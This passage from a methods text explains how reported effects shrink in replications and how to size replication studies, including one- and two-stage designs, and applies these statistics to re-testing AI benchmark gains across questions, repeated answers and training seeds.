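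This is another reason to run both models on both sets of questions. If both models' scores fall by similar amounts on the new questions, the test has become harder and the gain is intact. If the gain reappears on the old questions but not on the new ones, the developer may have chosen the version of the model that happened to suit the old questions, or the new questions may measure a somewhat different skill. Drawing the new questions in exactly the same way as the old ones would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

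### How much effects shrank in the social sciences

Social scientists have measured shrinkage across hundreds of claims. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. The project converted results to correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average effect was 0.403 in the original studies and about half that, 0.197, in the replications. Of the 97 original studies with positive results, 35 (36%) replicated with a significant effect in the same direction. If the original effects had all been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have replicated.

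The pattern of failures fits the winner's curse. Of the original studies with p-values below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with 18% of those with p-values above 0.04. The experience and expertise of the original and replicating teams made little difference. Unnoticed changes in participants, setting or procedure may still have altered some effects.

The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, covered a much wider range of social science. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports the programme's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, a drop of 58%. The programme used thirteen success criteria, and 49% of the papers met the one that required a significant result in the original direction. The replications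 had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, so small samples are a poor explanation for the failures if the original effect sizes were right.

The size of the drop depends on how it is calculated. The 58% figure gives each paper equal weight, but with equal weight for each claim, the median correlation fell only from 0.24 to 0.13. Squaring the correlations, which gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, increases the drop from 58% to 82%. The median also fell more where replicators collected new data (from 0.28 to 0.11) than where they used existing data (from 0.13 to 0.10).

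In *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026) report that the large replication projects together suggest that about half of claims replicate and that replication effects average about half the original size. They point out that the second figure combines true and false claims. If half the claims are false and the other half keep 80% of their reported effect, the average is 40%, which describes neither group. They also warn that a replication that reuses the original design can repeat its flaws, so even the smaller effects may be too large.

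### How the usual power calculation lowers success rates

Replicators have usually chosen a sample large enough to detect the originally reported effect with a set power, such as 90%. *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?* (Vu, 2023) shows that fewer than 90% of true claims should then be expected to replicate, even if the original estimates are right on average.

Suppose a method truly adds 8 points, and two studies estimate the gain at 10 and 6 points, so their average is correct. For 90% power, a replication needs a standard error equal to the estimate divided by 3.24 (1.96 for significance plus 1.28 for power). The replication planned around 10 points has a standard error of 3.1 points and only 74% power to detect the true gain of 8. The one planned around 6 points has a larger sample and 99% power. Their average power is 86%, below the 90% target, because power cannot exceed 100% and the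 extra power from an underestimate doesn't make up for the power lost to an equal overestimate.

Vu proves that the expected replication rate falls below the target whenever the target is at least about 83%, and that the shortfall is greater when the original studies had low power. Under this rule, a significant result from an original study with 33% power has only about a 50% chance of replicating, even if the replicator aimed for 90% and nobody misreported anything.

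Vu tested how much of the replication record this explains by predicting the outcomes of three replication projects from the original studies' data alone. The predictions allowed for selective publication but assumed that researchers had not manipulated their analyses and that the replications tested exactly the same effects.

| Field | Replication rate: predicted | Replication rate: observed | Replication effect as a share of the original: predicted | Replication effect as a share of the original: observed |
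|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 60% | 61% | 70% | 66% |
| Social science experiments | 54% | 57% | 53% | 44% |
| Psychology | 55% | 35% | 64% | 37% |

In economics and social science, replication rates were close to the model's predictions. This match is limited evidence for the model, because the economics project covered only 18 studies and the prediction has a standard error of 12 percentage points. In psychology, effects shrank much more than the model predicted, which suggests selective analysis in the original studies, real differences between the original tests and the replications, or both.

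### Why these fractions may not fit AI

The size of the winner's curse depends on the standard error relative to the gain, and this ratio varies enormously across AI tests. A reported AI gain therefore can't be assumed to be about twice the true one. The finding that effects shrink by about half is an average over particular studies, many of them small. The median sample behind the original psychology results was about 54.

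On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the measured difference between two models that each score around 77% has a standard error of 4.2 points, with one answer per question and no adjustment for the shared questions. If developers reported only statistically significant gains, they would report a true gain of 4 points as 10.5 points on average. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by 27.9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. If the true lead is about that large, reporting only significant gains would inflate it by less than 0.2 points.

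Developers also often announce gains without any significance test, so the first formula may not describe their selection. Choosing the best checkpoint inflates the reported gain by a number of points that doesn't depend on the size of the true gain. If it added 3 points, a reported gain of 4 would really be 1 (25% of the reported gain), and a reported gain of 20 would really be 17 (85%). If the developer chose the baseline the same way, most of the inflation would cancel.

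Van Zwet and Cator recommend a more formal correction: multiplying an estimate by τ²/(τ² + SE²), where τ is the typical size of true effects in the field. They assume for simplicity that those effects are spread evenly around zero. For the 8-point gain with its standard error of 2.76, the corrected gain is 5.4 points if τ is 4 and 7.1 points if τ is 8. Estimating τ for AI would require many comparisons that nobody had selected for their results. Assuming an even spread around zero may also be too pessimistic for a new model, because developers usually train new models to beat old ones.

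AI gains could shrink by more than half because weak baselines and test questions that leaked into the training data can inflate a gain however many questions the developer used, and neither formula accounts for these problems. A replicator can cautiously plan for half the reported gain, but should also estimate how much selection could have inflated it, given its standard error, how many versions the developer tried and how the developer chose the baseline.

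## Choosing a sample size for an effect smaller than the reported one

The replicator has to turn a guess about how much the gain will shrink into a number of questions. Detecting a 4-point gain takes about four times as many questions as detecting the full 8-point gain, so this guess often affects the cost of a replication more than any other choice.

### The sample-size formula

The calculation uses one number from the original test, t, which is the reported gain divided by its standard error. For the 8-point gain, t is 8/2.76, or 2.9. The replicator then assumes a *retained share*, d, the fraction of the reported gain that is real, and solves for c, the ratio of the new sample size to the original.

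A sample c times as large has a standard error √c times as small. If the true gain is d times the reported one, the replication will therefore find, on average, a gain of d·t·√c standard errors. Luck moves the actual result up or down by a draw from the standard normal distribution, and the result is significant if it exceeds 1.96. So

power = Φ(d·t·√c − 1.96).

For 90% power the expression in brackets must equal 1.28, because 90% of the bell curve lies below that point. Rearranging gives

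c = (1.96 + 1.28)²/(d²t²) ≈ 10.5/(d²t²).

*Power Calculations for Replication Studies* (Micheloud and Held, 2021) derives the same relationship and suggests d as a simple correction for inflated original results. The table shows c for three original results.

| Original result | d = 1 | d = 0.75 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2.0 (p = 0.046) | 2.63 | 4.67 | 10.51 |
| t = 2.8 (p = 0.005) | 1.34 | 2.38 | 5.36 |
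| t = 4.0 (p = 0.00006) | 0.66 | 1.17 | 2.63 |

The reported 8-point gain was measured on 500 questions. A replication needs about 630 questions if the true gain is 8 points, 1,110 if it is 6 points and 2,500 if it is 4 points.

Planning for the full gain saves money but risks missing a smaller one. A study sized for the full gain has 68% power if three quarters of the gain is real, and 37% if half is. These percentages are the same for every t because the formula already adjusts the sample size for the strength of the original result. A replicator who plans for half the gain when all of it is real will almost certainly detect it, and loses only the money spent on about 1,900 unnecessary questions.

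Copying the original sample size is often even worse. If the original result was only just significant, a replication of the same size has 50% power even if the reported effect is exactly right, which it usually isn't. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated the spread of true effects in psychology, experimental economics and social science. By their estimate, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 had only a 10% to 25% chance, depending on the field, of being significant again in a sample of the same size. A failed replication of that size is also weak evidence. In experimental economics, it raises the probability that the true effect is close to zero only from 16% to 21%.

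### Allowing for doubt about the original estimate

Calculating power at a single value of d assumes that the true gain is known. *Predictive power* instead averages the power over the plausible true gains. If the original test was unbiased and is the only evidence, these gains form a bell curve centered on the reported gain, with a standard deviation equal to the original standard error.

Measured in the replication's standard errors, this curve has its centre at √c·t and a standard deviation of √c. The replication's own luck adds a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the replication's result has a standard deviation of √(c + 1), and

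predictive power = Φ((√c·t − 1.96)/√(c + 1)).

As c grows, this approaches Φ(t), which equals 1 − p/2, where p is the original two-sided p-value. Predictive power can't exceed this limit, however large the replication, because a very large study would almost certainly show whether the true gain is positive, and it may not be. If the original p-value was 0.05, there is a 2.5% chance on these assumptions that the new model is worse, so predictive power cannot exceed 97.5%.

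If the original result has t = 2.8, a replication with 1.34 times the original sample (c = 1.34) has 90% power by the usual calculation but 80% predictive power. Reaching 90% predictive power requires c = 2.37, almost exactly what the simpler formula gives when the true effect is assumed to be 75% of the reported one (d = 0.75). The adjustment matters most for weak originals. According to *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018), 80% power requires up to 2 times the original sample by the usual calculation and up to 3.7 times by the predictive one. For the strongest originals considered, it requires 0.52 and 0.61 times the original sample, respectively.

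Micheloud and Held want replicators to use predictive power instead of the usual calculation. Predictive power doesn't correct for selection, so they also allow the replicator to multiply the centre of the curve by d. Doing both can require absurdly large samples. With t = 2.8 and d = 0.5, predictive power cannot exceed Φ(1.4), or 92%, and reaching 90% would take about 285 times the original sample. It seems more sensible to choose the sample with the simpler formula and report the predictive power beside it. For c = 5.36, the predictive power is 69%, which is a fairer estimate of the chance of success than the formula's 90%.

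### The Small Telescopes rule

Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) recommends a sample 2.5 times the original, regardless of the size of the reported effect. The title refers to an astronomer who reports finding a planet with a small telescope. If a larger telescope then fails to find it, the planet may still exist, but the small telescope could hardly have detected it.

The replicator first calculates the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 1.5 standard errors, or 4.2 points for the 500-question test. The replicator then uses a one-sided 5% test to check whether the new estimate is significantly below 4.2 points. If the true gain is zero, a sample 2.5 times the original size has about an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 4.2 points.

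In the example, the replicator would use 1,250 questions, and the standard error would be 1.75 points. An estimate below about 1.3 points would rule out a true gain of 4.2 points. The replicator could then conclude that any real gain is too small for the original test to have detected reliably, but not that there is no gain. An estimate above 3.4 points would be significantly different from zero. An estimate between 1.3 and 3.4 points would rule out neither a true gain of 4.2 points nor a gain of zero.

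The Small Telescopes test is useful when the original estimate is imprecise. FORRT's *Preregistration and Registered (Replication) Reports*, a guide for replicators, describes a correlation of −0.11 from 793 participants, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to −0.01. Ruling out every value in that interval would take 108,218 participants. The Small Telescopes test takes 3,569, even with the 95% power that FORRT recommends, which requires 4.5 times the original sample instead of the 2.5 times needed for 80% power. FORRT considers 80% too low because a replication that misses a real effect leads people to believe the effect is absent.

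Simonsohn (2016), in *The 90x75x50 heuristic*, argues that using a fixed multiple of the original sample size also avoids a weakness of the formula with d, which relies on the original study's noisy estimate. In his example, the original study has 50 people per group and 50% power. Planning for 75% of its significant estimate gives an average of 133 people per group, with a standard deviation of 50 because the original estimate varies by chance. The fixed multiple of 2.5 always gives 125. The formula also gives the largest samples for barely significant results, many of which may be false.

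But the rule isn't designed to detect a smaller gain. If half of the 8-point gain is real, 1,250 questions have only 63% power to detect it. Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Replication Studies*, adds that the 33% threshold is arbitrary, and that the smaller the original study, the easier its claim is to reject. The rule becomes needlessly demanding when the original study is very large. If the 8-point gain had come from 10,000 questions, the replicator would need 25,000 to rule out a gain of less than 1 point, which may be too small to matter to anyone. Lakens prefers to test against the smallest effect that matters, although he concedes that it is hard to specify.

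### What counts as the sample in an AI test

In most psychology experiments, the sample size is the number of people. Someone replicating an AI result can enlarge the study in several ways, which reduce different kinds of chance variation.

| What the replicator adds | What it averages out |
|---|---|
| New, unrelated questions | Luck in the choice of questions and in the answers |
| More answers to each question | Luck in the answers only |
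| More questions about the same passages or problems | Luck in the answers, but little of the luck in the choice of passages or problems |
| More models trained by the same method | Luck in training and in the answers |

For an AI test, "2.5 times the original sample" is ambiguous because it could mean more questions or more answers to the same questions. The formula for c assumes that variance is inversely proportional to the sample size, which is true when adding independent questions but not when adding answers. A safer target is the standard error of the gain, which for 90% power must be no more than the assumed true gain divided by 3.24. If half of the 8 points is real, the limit is 4/3.24, or 1.23 points. The replicator can calculate this limit even when the developer gave no standard error, and then find the cheapest way to reach it.

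### Why more answers can't replace more questions

Miller supplies the variance needed for this calculation. On each question, a model has some long-run chance of answering correctly, which he calls x. When models A and B both answer the same n questions K times each, the variance of the measured gain is

Var(gain) = (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n,

with ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B).

Here σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's answers vary on a given question, and ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies across questions. Pairing helps because the covariance reduces ω², and it does so more when the same questions are hard for both models. Every term is divided by n, but only σ_A² and σ_B² are also divided by K.

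Suppose, as before, that two thirds of each model's variance comes from its answers, and that the two models' values of x have a correlation of 0.5. In the running example, σ_A² + σ_B² is then 0.254 and ω² is 0.064.

| Answers per question, each model | Standard error, 500 questions | Power if true gain is 4 points | Power if true gain is 2 points | Questions for 90% power at 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
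| 1 | 2.5 points | 35% | 12% | 2,090 |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 75% | 26% | 750 |
| 25 | 1.2 points | 91% | 38% | 490 |
| Unlimited | 1.1 points | 94% | 42% | 420 |

As with a single score, collecting more answers per question soon stops helping much. If the true gain is 2 points, a test with 500 questions cannot exceed 42% power, however many times each question is answered. Repetition can also raise the total number of answers needed. Detecting a 4-point gain with 90% power takes about 4,200 answers with one per question, 7,500 with five and 24,000 with 25. If new questions are easy to obtain, it is generally better to add questions and repeat each one less. If experts have to write every question, or each is a long agent task that takes days to build, repetition may cost less.

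Many tests have a fixed set of questions. Miller considers one with 198, the size of GPQA Diamond, and asks what gain it can detect with 80% power. On his assumptions, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers that gain from 12.9 points to 6.8, and unlimited answers would lower it only to 5.7. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5, but he sets ω² at 1/9 when his assumptions imply 1/12. The same slip raises his estimate of the questions needed to detect a 3-point gain from about 730 to 969.)

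This assumes that the claim extends beyond the questions in the test. If the claim is only about the developer's 500 questions, only the model's answers vary, and sampling five answers per question reduces the standard error to 1.0 point. That is precise enough for a re-run on the same questions, but not for a replication with new ones.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, published after Miller's paper, measured these components for more than 100,000 pairs of models. The answers usually contributed more variation than the questions. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers, close to the ratio in the table. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one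 answer per task from each model. Using the pairing and averaging several answers per task reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

The same work reports that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a gain is often about as large as the standard error of a single score, so the latter can be used for planning. For 500 questions and scores in the seventies, that is about 2.0 points rather than the 2.5 in the table, so the example may slightly overstate the uncertainty. The measurements come only from tests that score answers as right or wrong, and the pattern may not hold for other tests.

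Several common practices make a result look more precise than it is. One is to treat 500 questions with five answers each as 2,500 independent questions, which would give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of the correct 1.5. Another is to use the spread between repeated runs as the error bar. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret video, the scores from three runs of one model at temperature zero had a standard deviation of less than half a point on every task measured. *VANTAGE-Bench* warns against using this spread to compare models, because all three runs used the same questions.

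Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the uncertainty either. In one of Miller's examples, it eliminates the variance among answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question is unchanged, and averaging repeated answers to each question can no longer reduce any of it.

To choose K and n, the replicator needs estimates of ω² and the two σ² terms. These can come from published question-level results or from a pilot in which both models answer some questions several times. The replicator shouldn't use a pilot to estimate the gain itself, because small pilots are far too imprecise for that, as FORRT warns.

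### Related questions

The multilingual test MGSM has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points when he allowed for this grouping by problem and 0.86 when he did not. The ratio is 1.88, and the required sample size varies with the square of this ratio, so the 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 710 independent ones. By the same calculation, the 9,622 questions in the reading test DROP, which concern 588 passages, are equivalent to about 1,030.

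A replicator should therefore add new problems or passages rather than more questions about the old ones. This matters especially when a language model writes the new questions by rewording existing ones, since a thousand variants of 100 problems may provide little more information than the original 100. The correction for related questions can differ between a gain and a score, because pairing the two models' results on each question removes some of what related questions have in common. Miller's method accounts for this by grouping the differences between the two models instead of their separate scores.

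### How many models to train

A claim about a released model concerns one fixed set of weights, so the replicator needs to sample only questions and answers. A claim that a training method produces better models concerns every model the method might produce, so the replicator also needs to sample training runs. Random variation between runs can change many answers at once, so adding questions doesn't average it out. If the scores of models trained the same way have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference in score between one model from each method has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many questions the test has.

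In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report discovering how much scores varied between seeds late in a project to train models to reason in Greek. They had already spent several weeks building new training data to improve accuracy. When they trained one version of a Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any difference they had been trying to explain.

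The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. For two methods with m trained models each, the formula becomes

m = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × s/Δ)²,

where s is that standard deviation and Δ is the difference to detect. The project's largest effect, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 seeds per method for 90% power. An effect of 3.2 points would have needed about 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could afford neither.

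These numbers are very uncertain because they are based on only three runs. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per method for the 6.3-point effect. The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but two runs scored close together and one far below, which looks more like an occasional training failure. The estimate comes from a single configuration of one model, so it is a warning rather than a standard requirement for AI research.

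One accuracy effect in the project did survive, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes (p = 0.0008). It came from 15 separately trained models instead of a single pair. Replicators testing a general claim about a method may be able to do something similar by counting models trained with slightly different data or settings as repetitions.

Some tests are less sensitive to the seed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared models that differed only in their training seeds. On one test, significant differences appeared more often than random variation in the questions and answers would produce, and on another, HellaSwag, they appeared less often. A replicator should check how much the seed affects their chosen test before using a figure for s from elsewhere.

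### Choosing the retained share for AI

AI research has no agreed value for d. The nearest precedent is the Social Science Replication Project, which set its sample sizes to detect first 75% of each reported effect and then, if necessary, 50%. It chose 50% because effects in the earlier psychology project had shrunk by about half. Held, Micheloud and colleagues call this kind of fixed reduction arbitrary in their software guide, *Design and Analysis of Replication Studies with ReplicationSuccess*. Heyard, Held and He (2025) report in *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* that shrinkage within large replication projects often varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so no single d would have suited every study.

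Alternatively, d can depend on the strength of the original evidence, as it does in Pawel and Held's *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*. In the simplest version, d = 1 − 1/t², which gives 0.75 for a barely significant result with t = 2, 0.88 for the 8-point gain and 0.99 for a result with t = 10. This formula corrects only for noise in the estimate, not for weak baselines, leaked questions or the choice of the best checkpoint.

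The replicator can sometimes estimate those effects directly. In the earlier case where choosing the best checkpoint added about 3 points to only the new model's score, d would be 5/8, or about 0.63. But developers rarely disclose how many versions they tried.

The best starting point may be the smallest gain that would change a decision. Suppose customers would pay to switch models for an improvement of 3 points but not for less. The replicator then plans for 3 points (d = 0.375), whatever fraction of the reported gain they expect to be real. A negative result is useful because the study would probably have detected a gain large enough to matter.

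For safety claims, this approach usually requires larger samples, since even a small reduction in serious harm can be worth having. In the earlier example, a training method reportedly cuts harmful behaviour from 10% of cases to 5%. Detecting the full reduction with 90% power takes about 580 separate cases per model, while detecting half of it, from 10% to 7.5%, takes about 2,680. Halving the effect would quadruple the sample size if the variance stayed the same, but here the sample size grows 4.6 times because outcomes vary more at a failure rate of 7.5% than at 5%. When failures are rare, the replicator should recalculate the variance for each assumed effect instead of using the general formula.

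Without evidence for a particular value of d, 0.5 is a reasonable cautious choice for a gain whose t is below about 4. Stronger results need few or no extra questions for the same caution. At t = 6, detecting half the reported gain takes only 1.2 times the original sample. If the budget is fixed, the replicator can instead calculate and publish the smallest gain the study can detect. With 500 new questions and five answers to each, that is 4.9 points at 90% power, or 61% of the reported gain. A nonsignificant result would then be reasonable evidence against a gain of 5 points or more, but a gain of 3 points would still be entirely possible.

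## The two-stage design step by step

A replicator who chooses a sample large enough to detect a gain half the reported size wastes most of the questions if the report was accurate. A two-stage design reduces this waste by starting with a sample large enough to detect most of the reported gain and enlarging it only if the first result is not significant.

### The Social Science Replication Project

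The design's best-known use is the Social Science Replication Project. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) replicated 21 experiments that the two journals had published between 2010 and 2015. They included every paper that compared experimental treatments on students or other easily recruited adults, reported a significant effect and needed no unusual equipment. From each paper they normally chose the first study with a significant effect. Earlier projects had chosen the last one, and the team worried that authors would learn to put their most reliable study last.

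For each experiment, the replicators sent a plan to the original authors for comment and preregistered it before collecting any data. The plans all used the same rule:

1. Collect enough data for 90% power to detect 75% of the original effect.
2. If the result is significant (two-sided p < 0.05) and in the original direction, stop and count the study as replicated.
3. If not, collect more data, until the two samples together have 90% power to detect 50% of the original effect.
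4. Test all the data together by the same criterion.

The samples averaged about three times the original size at stage 1 and six times after stage 2. Twelve studies were significant at stage 1. The team stopped eleven of them and continued the twelfth by mistake. Two of the ten studies that went on to stage 2 replicated, bringing the total to 13 of 21 (62%).

The replication effects averaged about half the original size, but few individual studies were close to that average. The 13 successful replications averaged 74% of the original effect (95% interval 60% to 89%), and the other eight averaged about zero. The 74% is probably slightly high, because it covers only studies that reached significance. A statistical model that jointly estimated the share of true findings and their shrinkage put true effects at 71% of the original size. Both figures suggest that 50% was a cautious target for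 true effects, as Camerer and colleagues acknowledge.

Micheloud and Held list the results of all ten continued studies at each stage. Three of them show what a second stage can do. Effects are correlations, and each study is named after the original's first author.

| Study | Original effect | Stage 1 | All data | Final sample relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duncan | 0.67 | 0.18 (p = 0.29) | 0.44 (p = 0.00001) | 7.4 times |
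| Pyc | 0.38 | 0.15 (p = 0.09) | 0.15 (p = 0.009) | 9.2 times |
| Ackerman | 0.27 | 0.14 (p = 0.02) | 0.06 (p = 0.125) | 11.7 times |

In Duncan, a memory experiment, the effect after stage 1 was about a quarter of the original and far from significant, so a single-stage project would have recorded a failure. With all 92 participants, the effect was two thirds of the original and the evidence for it was very strong. In Pyc, the estimate did not change between the stages, but the larger sample made it precise enough to distinguish from zero.

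The team continued Ackerman by mistake. An error in the first analysis gave a p-value above 0.05, and the team found the error only when it had almost finished collecting the second sample. Under the protocol, Ackerman should have stopped as a success, which would have made the total 14 of 21. The team instead counted the result from all the data, because it was the most informative. So the only stage 1 success that anyone tested further failed when all the data were counted. One case can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to treat a barely significant stage 1 result with caution.

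The original researchers pointed out that stage 1 of the Duncan replication would already have been significant (p = 0.035) if the analysis had used participants' own reports of what they remembered. The replicators kept to the measure in their plan, which is the only way to stop such choices from deciding whether a study continues. For another study, Sparrow, the original paper reported a sample of 46 people, but the study had used 69. The replicators based their sample size on the wrong figure, so their power was about 81% instead of the planned 90%.

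### An 8-point gain in two stages

Suppose again that a paper reports 78% for a new model and 70% for the old one. Suppose also that on 20% of the questions, only one of the two models is right (the new one on 14%, the old one on 6%).

Score each question +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gain, Δ. Their squares are 1 on every disagreement and 0 elsewhere, so the squares average q, the share of disagreements. The variance is therefore q − Δ², and for 90% power the replicator needs

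n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (q − Δ²)/Δ².

With q = 0.20, detecting the full 8-point gain takes 318 questions. Stage 1 has to detect a 6-point gain, which takes 574. The full study has to detect a 4-point gain, which takes 1,303, so stage 2 adds 729. The earlier calculation ignored pairing and gave numbers about twice as large, such as 2,500 questions for a 4-point gain.

The disagreement rate affects the sample size almost as much as the gain does. If the models disagreed on 30% of questions, the replicator would need 866 questions for stage 1 and 1,960 in total. The replicator can get the rate from published results for each question or from a short pilot. For effects on other scales, the software that Held and colleagues describe calculates the sample size for any retained share. It also includes the project's data from both stages for practice.

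Suppose that at stage 1 only one model is right on 115 of the 574 questions, the new model on 66 and the old model on 49. The difference is 17 questions, or 3.0 points, with a standard error of 1.9 points and p = 0.11, so the study continues. In the next 729 questions, the new model alone is right on 87 and the old model alone on 59. Over all 1,303 questions, the gain is 45 questions, or 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points, a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.9 points, and p = 0.005. The gain has replicated, but at less than half its reported size.

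Before starting, the replicator can calculate how often the design will succeed. If the true gain is δ, the chance of a significant result from n questions is

Φ(δ/SE − 1.96), with SE = √((q − δ²)/n).

If the true gain is 4 points, the standard error at stage 1 is 1.86 points. The gain is 2.15 standard errors from zero, so the chance of success at stage 1 is Φ(0.19), or 58%. The chance of success at either stage is less than the sum of the chances at each stage, because the final test includes the stage 1 data. The two test results have a correlation of √(574/1,303), or 0.66, and the figures in the table account for this correlation.

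| True gain | Share of the reported gain | Significant at stage 1 | Significant if all 1,303 questions are tested | Success at either stage | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 100% | 99% | >99% | >99% | 580 |
| 6 points | 75% | 90% | >99% | >99% | 647 |
| 4 points | 50% | 58% | 90% | 91% | 883 |
| 2 points | 25% | 19% | 37% | 41% | 1,166 |
| 0 points | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 1,285 |

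The last column shows the saving. If the report is accurate, the study nearly always ends after 574 questions. If the true gain is half the reported one, the study averages 883 questions and detects the gain nine times in ten.

A failure at the end is about 11 times as likely with no gain as with a 4-point gain, so it is strong evidence against a 4-point gain. But it is only 1.6 times as likely with no gain as with a 2-point gain, so the replicator can't conclude from it that the new model is no better.

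Stopping early also inflates the estimate, through the same winner's curse that affects original results. When the true gain is 4 points, the average estimate from studies that succeed at stage 1 will be 5.3 points. A replicator who needs an accurate estimate of the gain as well as a yes or no may prefer to run all 1,303 questions.

That choice also often makes sense in AI because a model can answer 1,303 multiple-choice questions in an afternoon, whereas recruiting people takes months. Testing all the questions at once has 90% power to detect a 4-point gain, almost the same as the two-stage design, and has a lower false-positive rate. Two stages are worthwhile when questions are expensive, for instance if experts have to write them or if each is an agent task that takes hours of computing.

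### When the test has only 500 questions

Many AI tests have too few questions for even the first stage. If a test has only 500 questions, using all of them gives 98% power to detect the full 8-point gain, 86% for a gain of 6 points, 52% for 4 and 17% for 2. The smallest gain it can detect with 90% power is 6.4 points, or 80% of the reported gain.

A sensible approach is to treat the 500 questions as a slightly undersized stage 1. The study can stop if the result is significant. Otherwise, stage 2 needs about 800 new questions, written or collected in the same way as the old ones. The plan should specify in advance how to produce them. The report should give the gain for the old questions, the new questions and both combined, since the new ones may be harder or measure something slightly different.

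Social scientists have faced a similar limit. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) used the two-stage rule for replications that collected new data. Replications that had to rely on existing data needed a sample with at least 50% power to detect the full original effect. In the AI example, that would be only 117 questions, far too few for a failed replication to be informative. But the project excluded from its main analysis six replications with less than 80% power to detect 75% of the original effect. The 500-question test would pass this stricter check.

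Asking the same 500 questions again can replace asking new ones only in some cases, because it reduces the random variation in the models' answers but not the variation from the choice of questions. The 1,303-question target assumes one answer per question from each model. Repeating 500 questions can match that target's standard error only if the choice of questions accounts for less than 38% (500/1,303) of the variance in the gain. With a larger share, such as half, no number of repeats is enough. If the share is a third, 14 answers per question from each model are enough for 90% power to detect 4 points, but that takes 7,000 answers per model instead of 1,303.

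The share varies widely in practice. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested ways of giving language models comments on code, with 13 runs of each task. Depending on the model and the outcome, 13 runs of one task gave as much information as about five runs on separate tasks, or barely more than one. The study's original power calculation counted pairs of runs instead of tasks. The paper's final version reports the smallest effects the study could detect at the level of tasks.

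A power analysis can also underestimate a study's power. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, averaged two or three answers per case, but an early version of its power analysis assumed only one. The corrected power figures were roughly twice as favourable. A replicator should calculate power for the number of questions and answers the study will actually use.

If the replicator can't get new questions and repeating the existing ones wouldn't help enough, they can publish the 500-question result alongside the 6.4-point limit. They should call a nonsignificant result inconclusive rather than a failure to replicate.

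### Objections to the design

Simonsohn criticised the project's rule in 2016, while it was still a plan, as "noisy and wasteful". It is noisy because, as mentioned earlier, the sample size depends on an imprecise original estimate. A more powerful original study doesn't solve this problem. In his simulations, raising the original's power from 50% to 80% increased the standard deviation of the stage 1 sample size from 37% to 46% of its average.

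The AI example has the same problem. With 500 questions in the original test, the standard error of the 8-point gain is about 2 points. If the same two models had happened to show a gain of 10 points, the rule would require 831 questions in total, and if they had shown 6 points, it would require 2,325. An original test that overestimates the gain by chance therefore leads to a smaller replication, although it needs a larger one.

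Setting the targets in points instead of percentages solves this. If 4 points is the smallest gain that matters, the replicator can plan the full study for 4 points and stage 1 for 6, whatever the original test reported. The two-stage structure works with any pair of targets, and there is no statistical reason to prefer 75% and 50%.

Simonsohn objects that the rule is wasteful when the original result is a false positive. In his example, the original study had 20 people per group. The rule would prescribe on average 67 people per group for the first replication, which would almost always fail, and then a second one with 150. He estimated that the rule generally uses about 12 times the original sample on a false positive, and 14 times if the original p-value was 0.049. His Small Telescopes rule prescribes 2.5 times the original sample. In the example, that is 50 people per group, which would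 give an 80% chance of showing that the original study could not have detected the effect.

The figure of 12 seems too high for the design the project used. It appears to add all of the second sample to the first, whereas the project counted the first sample towards the second target. With the project's method, the total in Simonsohn's example is about 150 people per group, or 7.5 times the original. Based on the relative sizes that Micheloud and Held report, the project's eight failed replications used 7.9 times the original sample on average.

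That is still a lot of data to collect on effects that averaged about zero, but the amount depends on how strong the original evidence was. The 8-point gain is about four standard errors from zero, so the full study needs only 2.6 times the original 500 questions, almost the same as Small Telescopes would prescribe. Replicating a barely significant result would take more than ten times the original sample, so a replicator with a limited budget might leave such claims for last.

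The waste was also partly avoidable, because the project had no rule for stopping unpromising studies early. Micheloud and Held calculated the predictive power of each continued study at the end of stage 1, using only the replication data. Stopping every study with predictive power below 30% would have ended six of the eight eventual failures, each with at least half of its planned sample still to collect. The two studies that succeeded, Duncan (43%) and Pyc (71%), would have continued. Ten studies are too few to show that 30% is the right limit, and a limit of 50% would have stopped Duncan.

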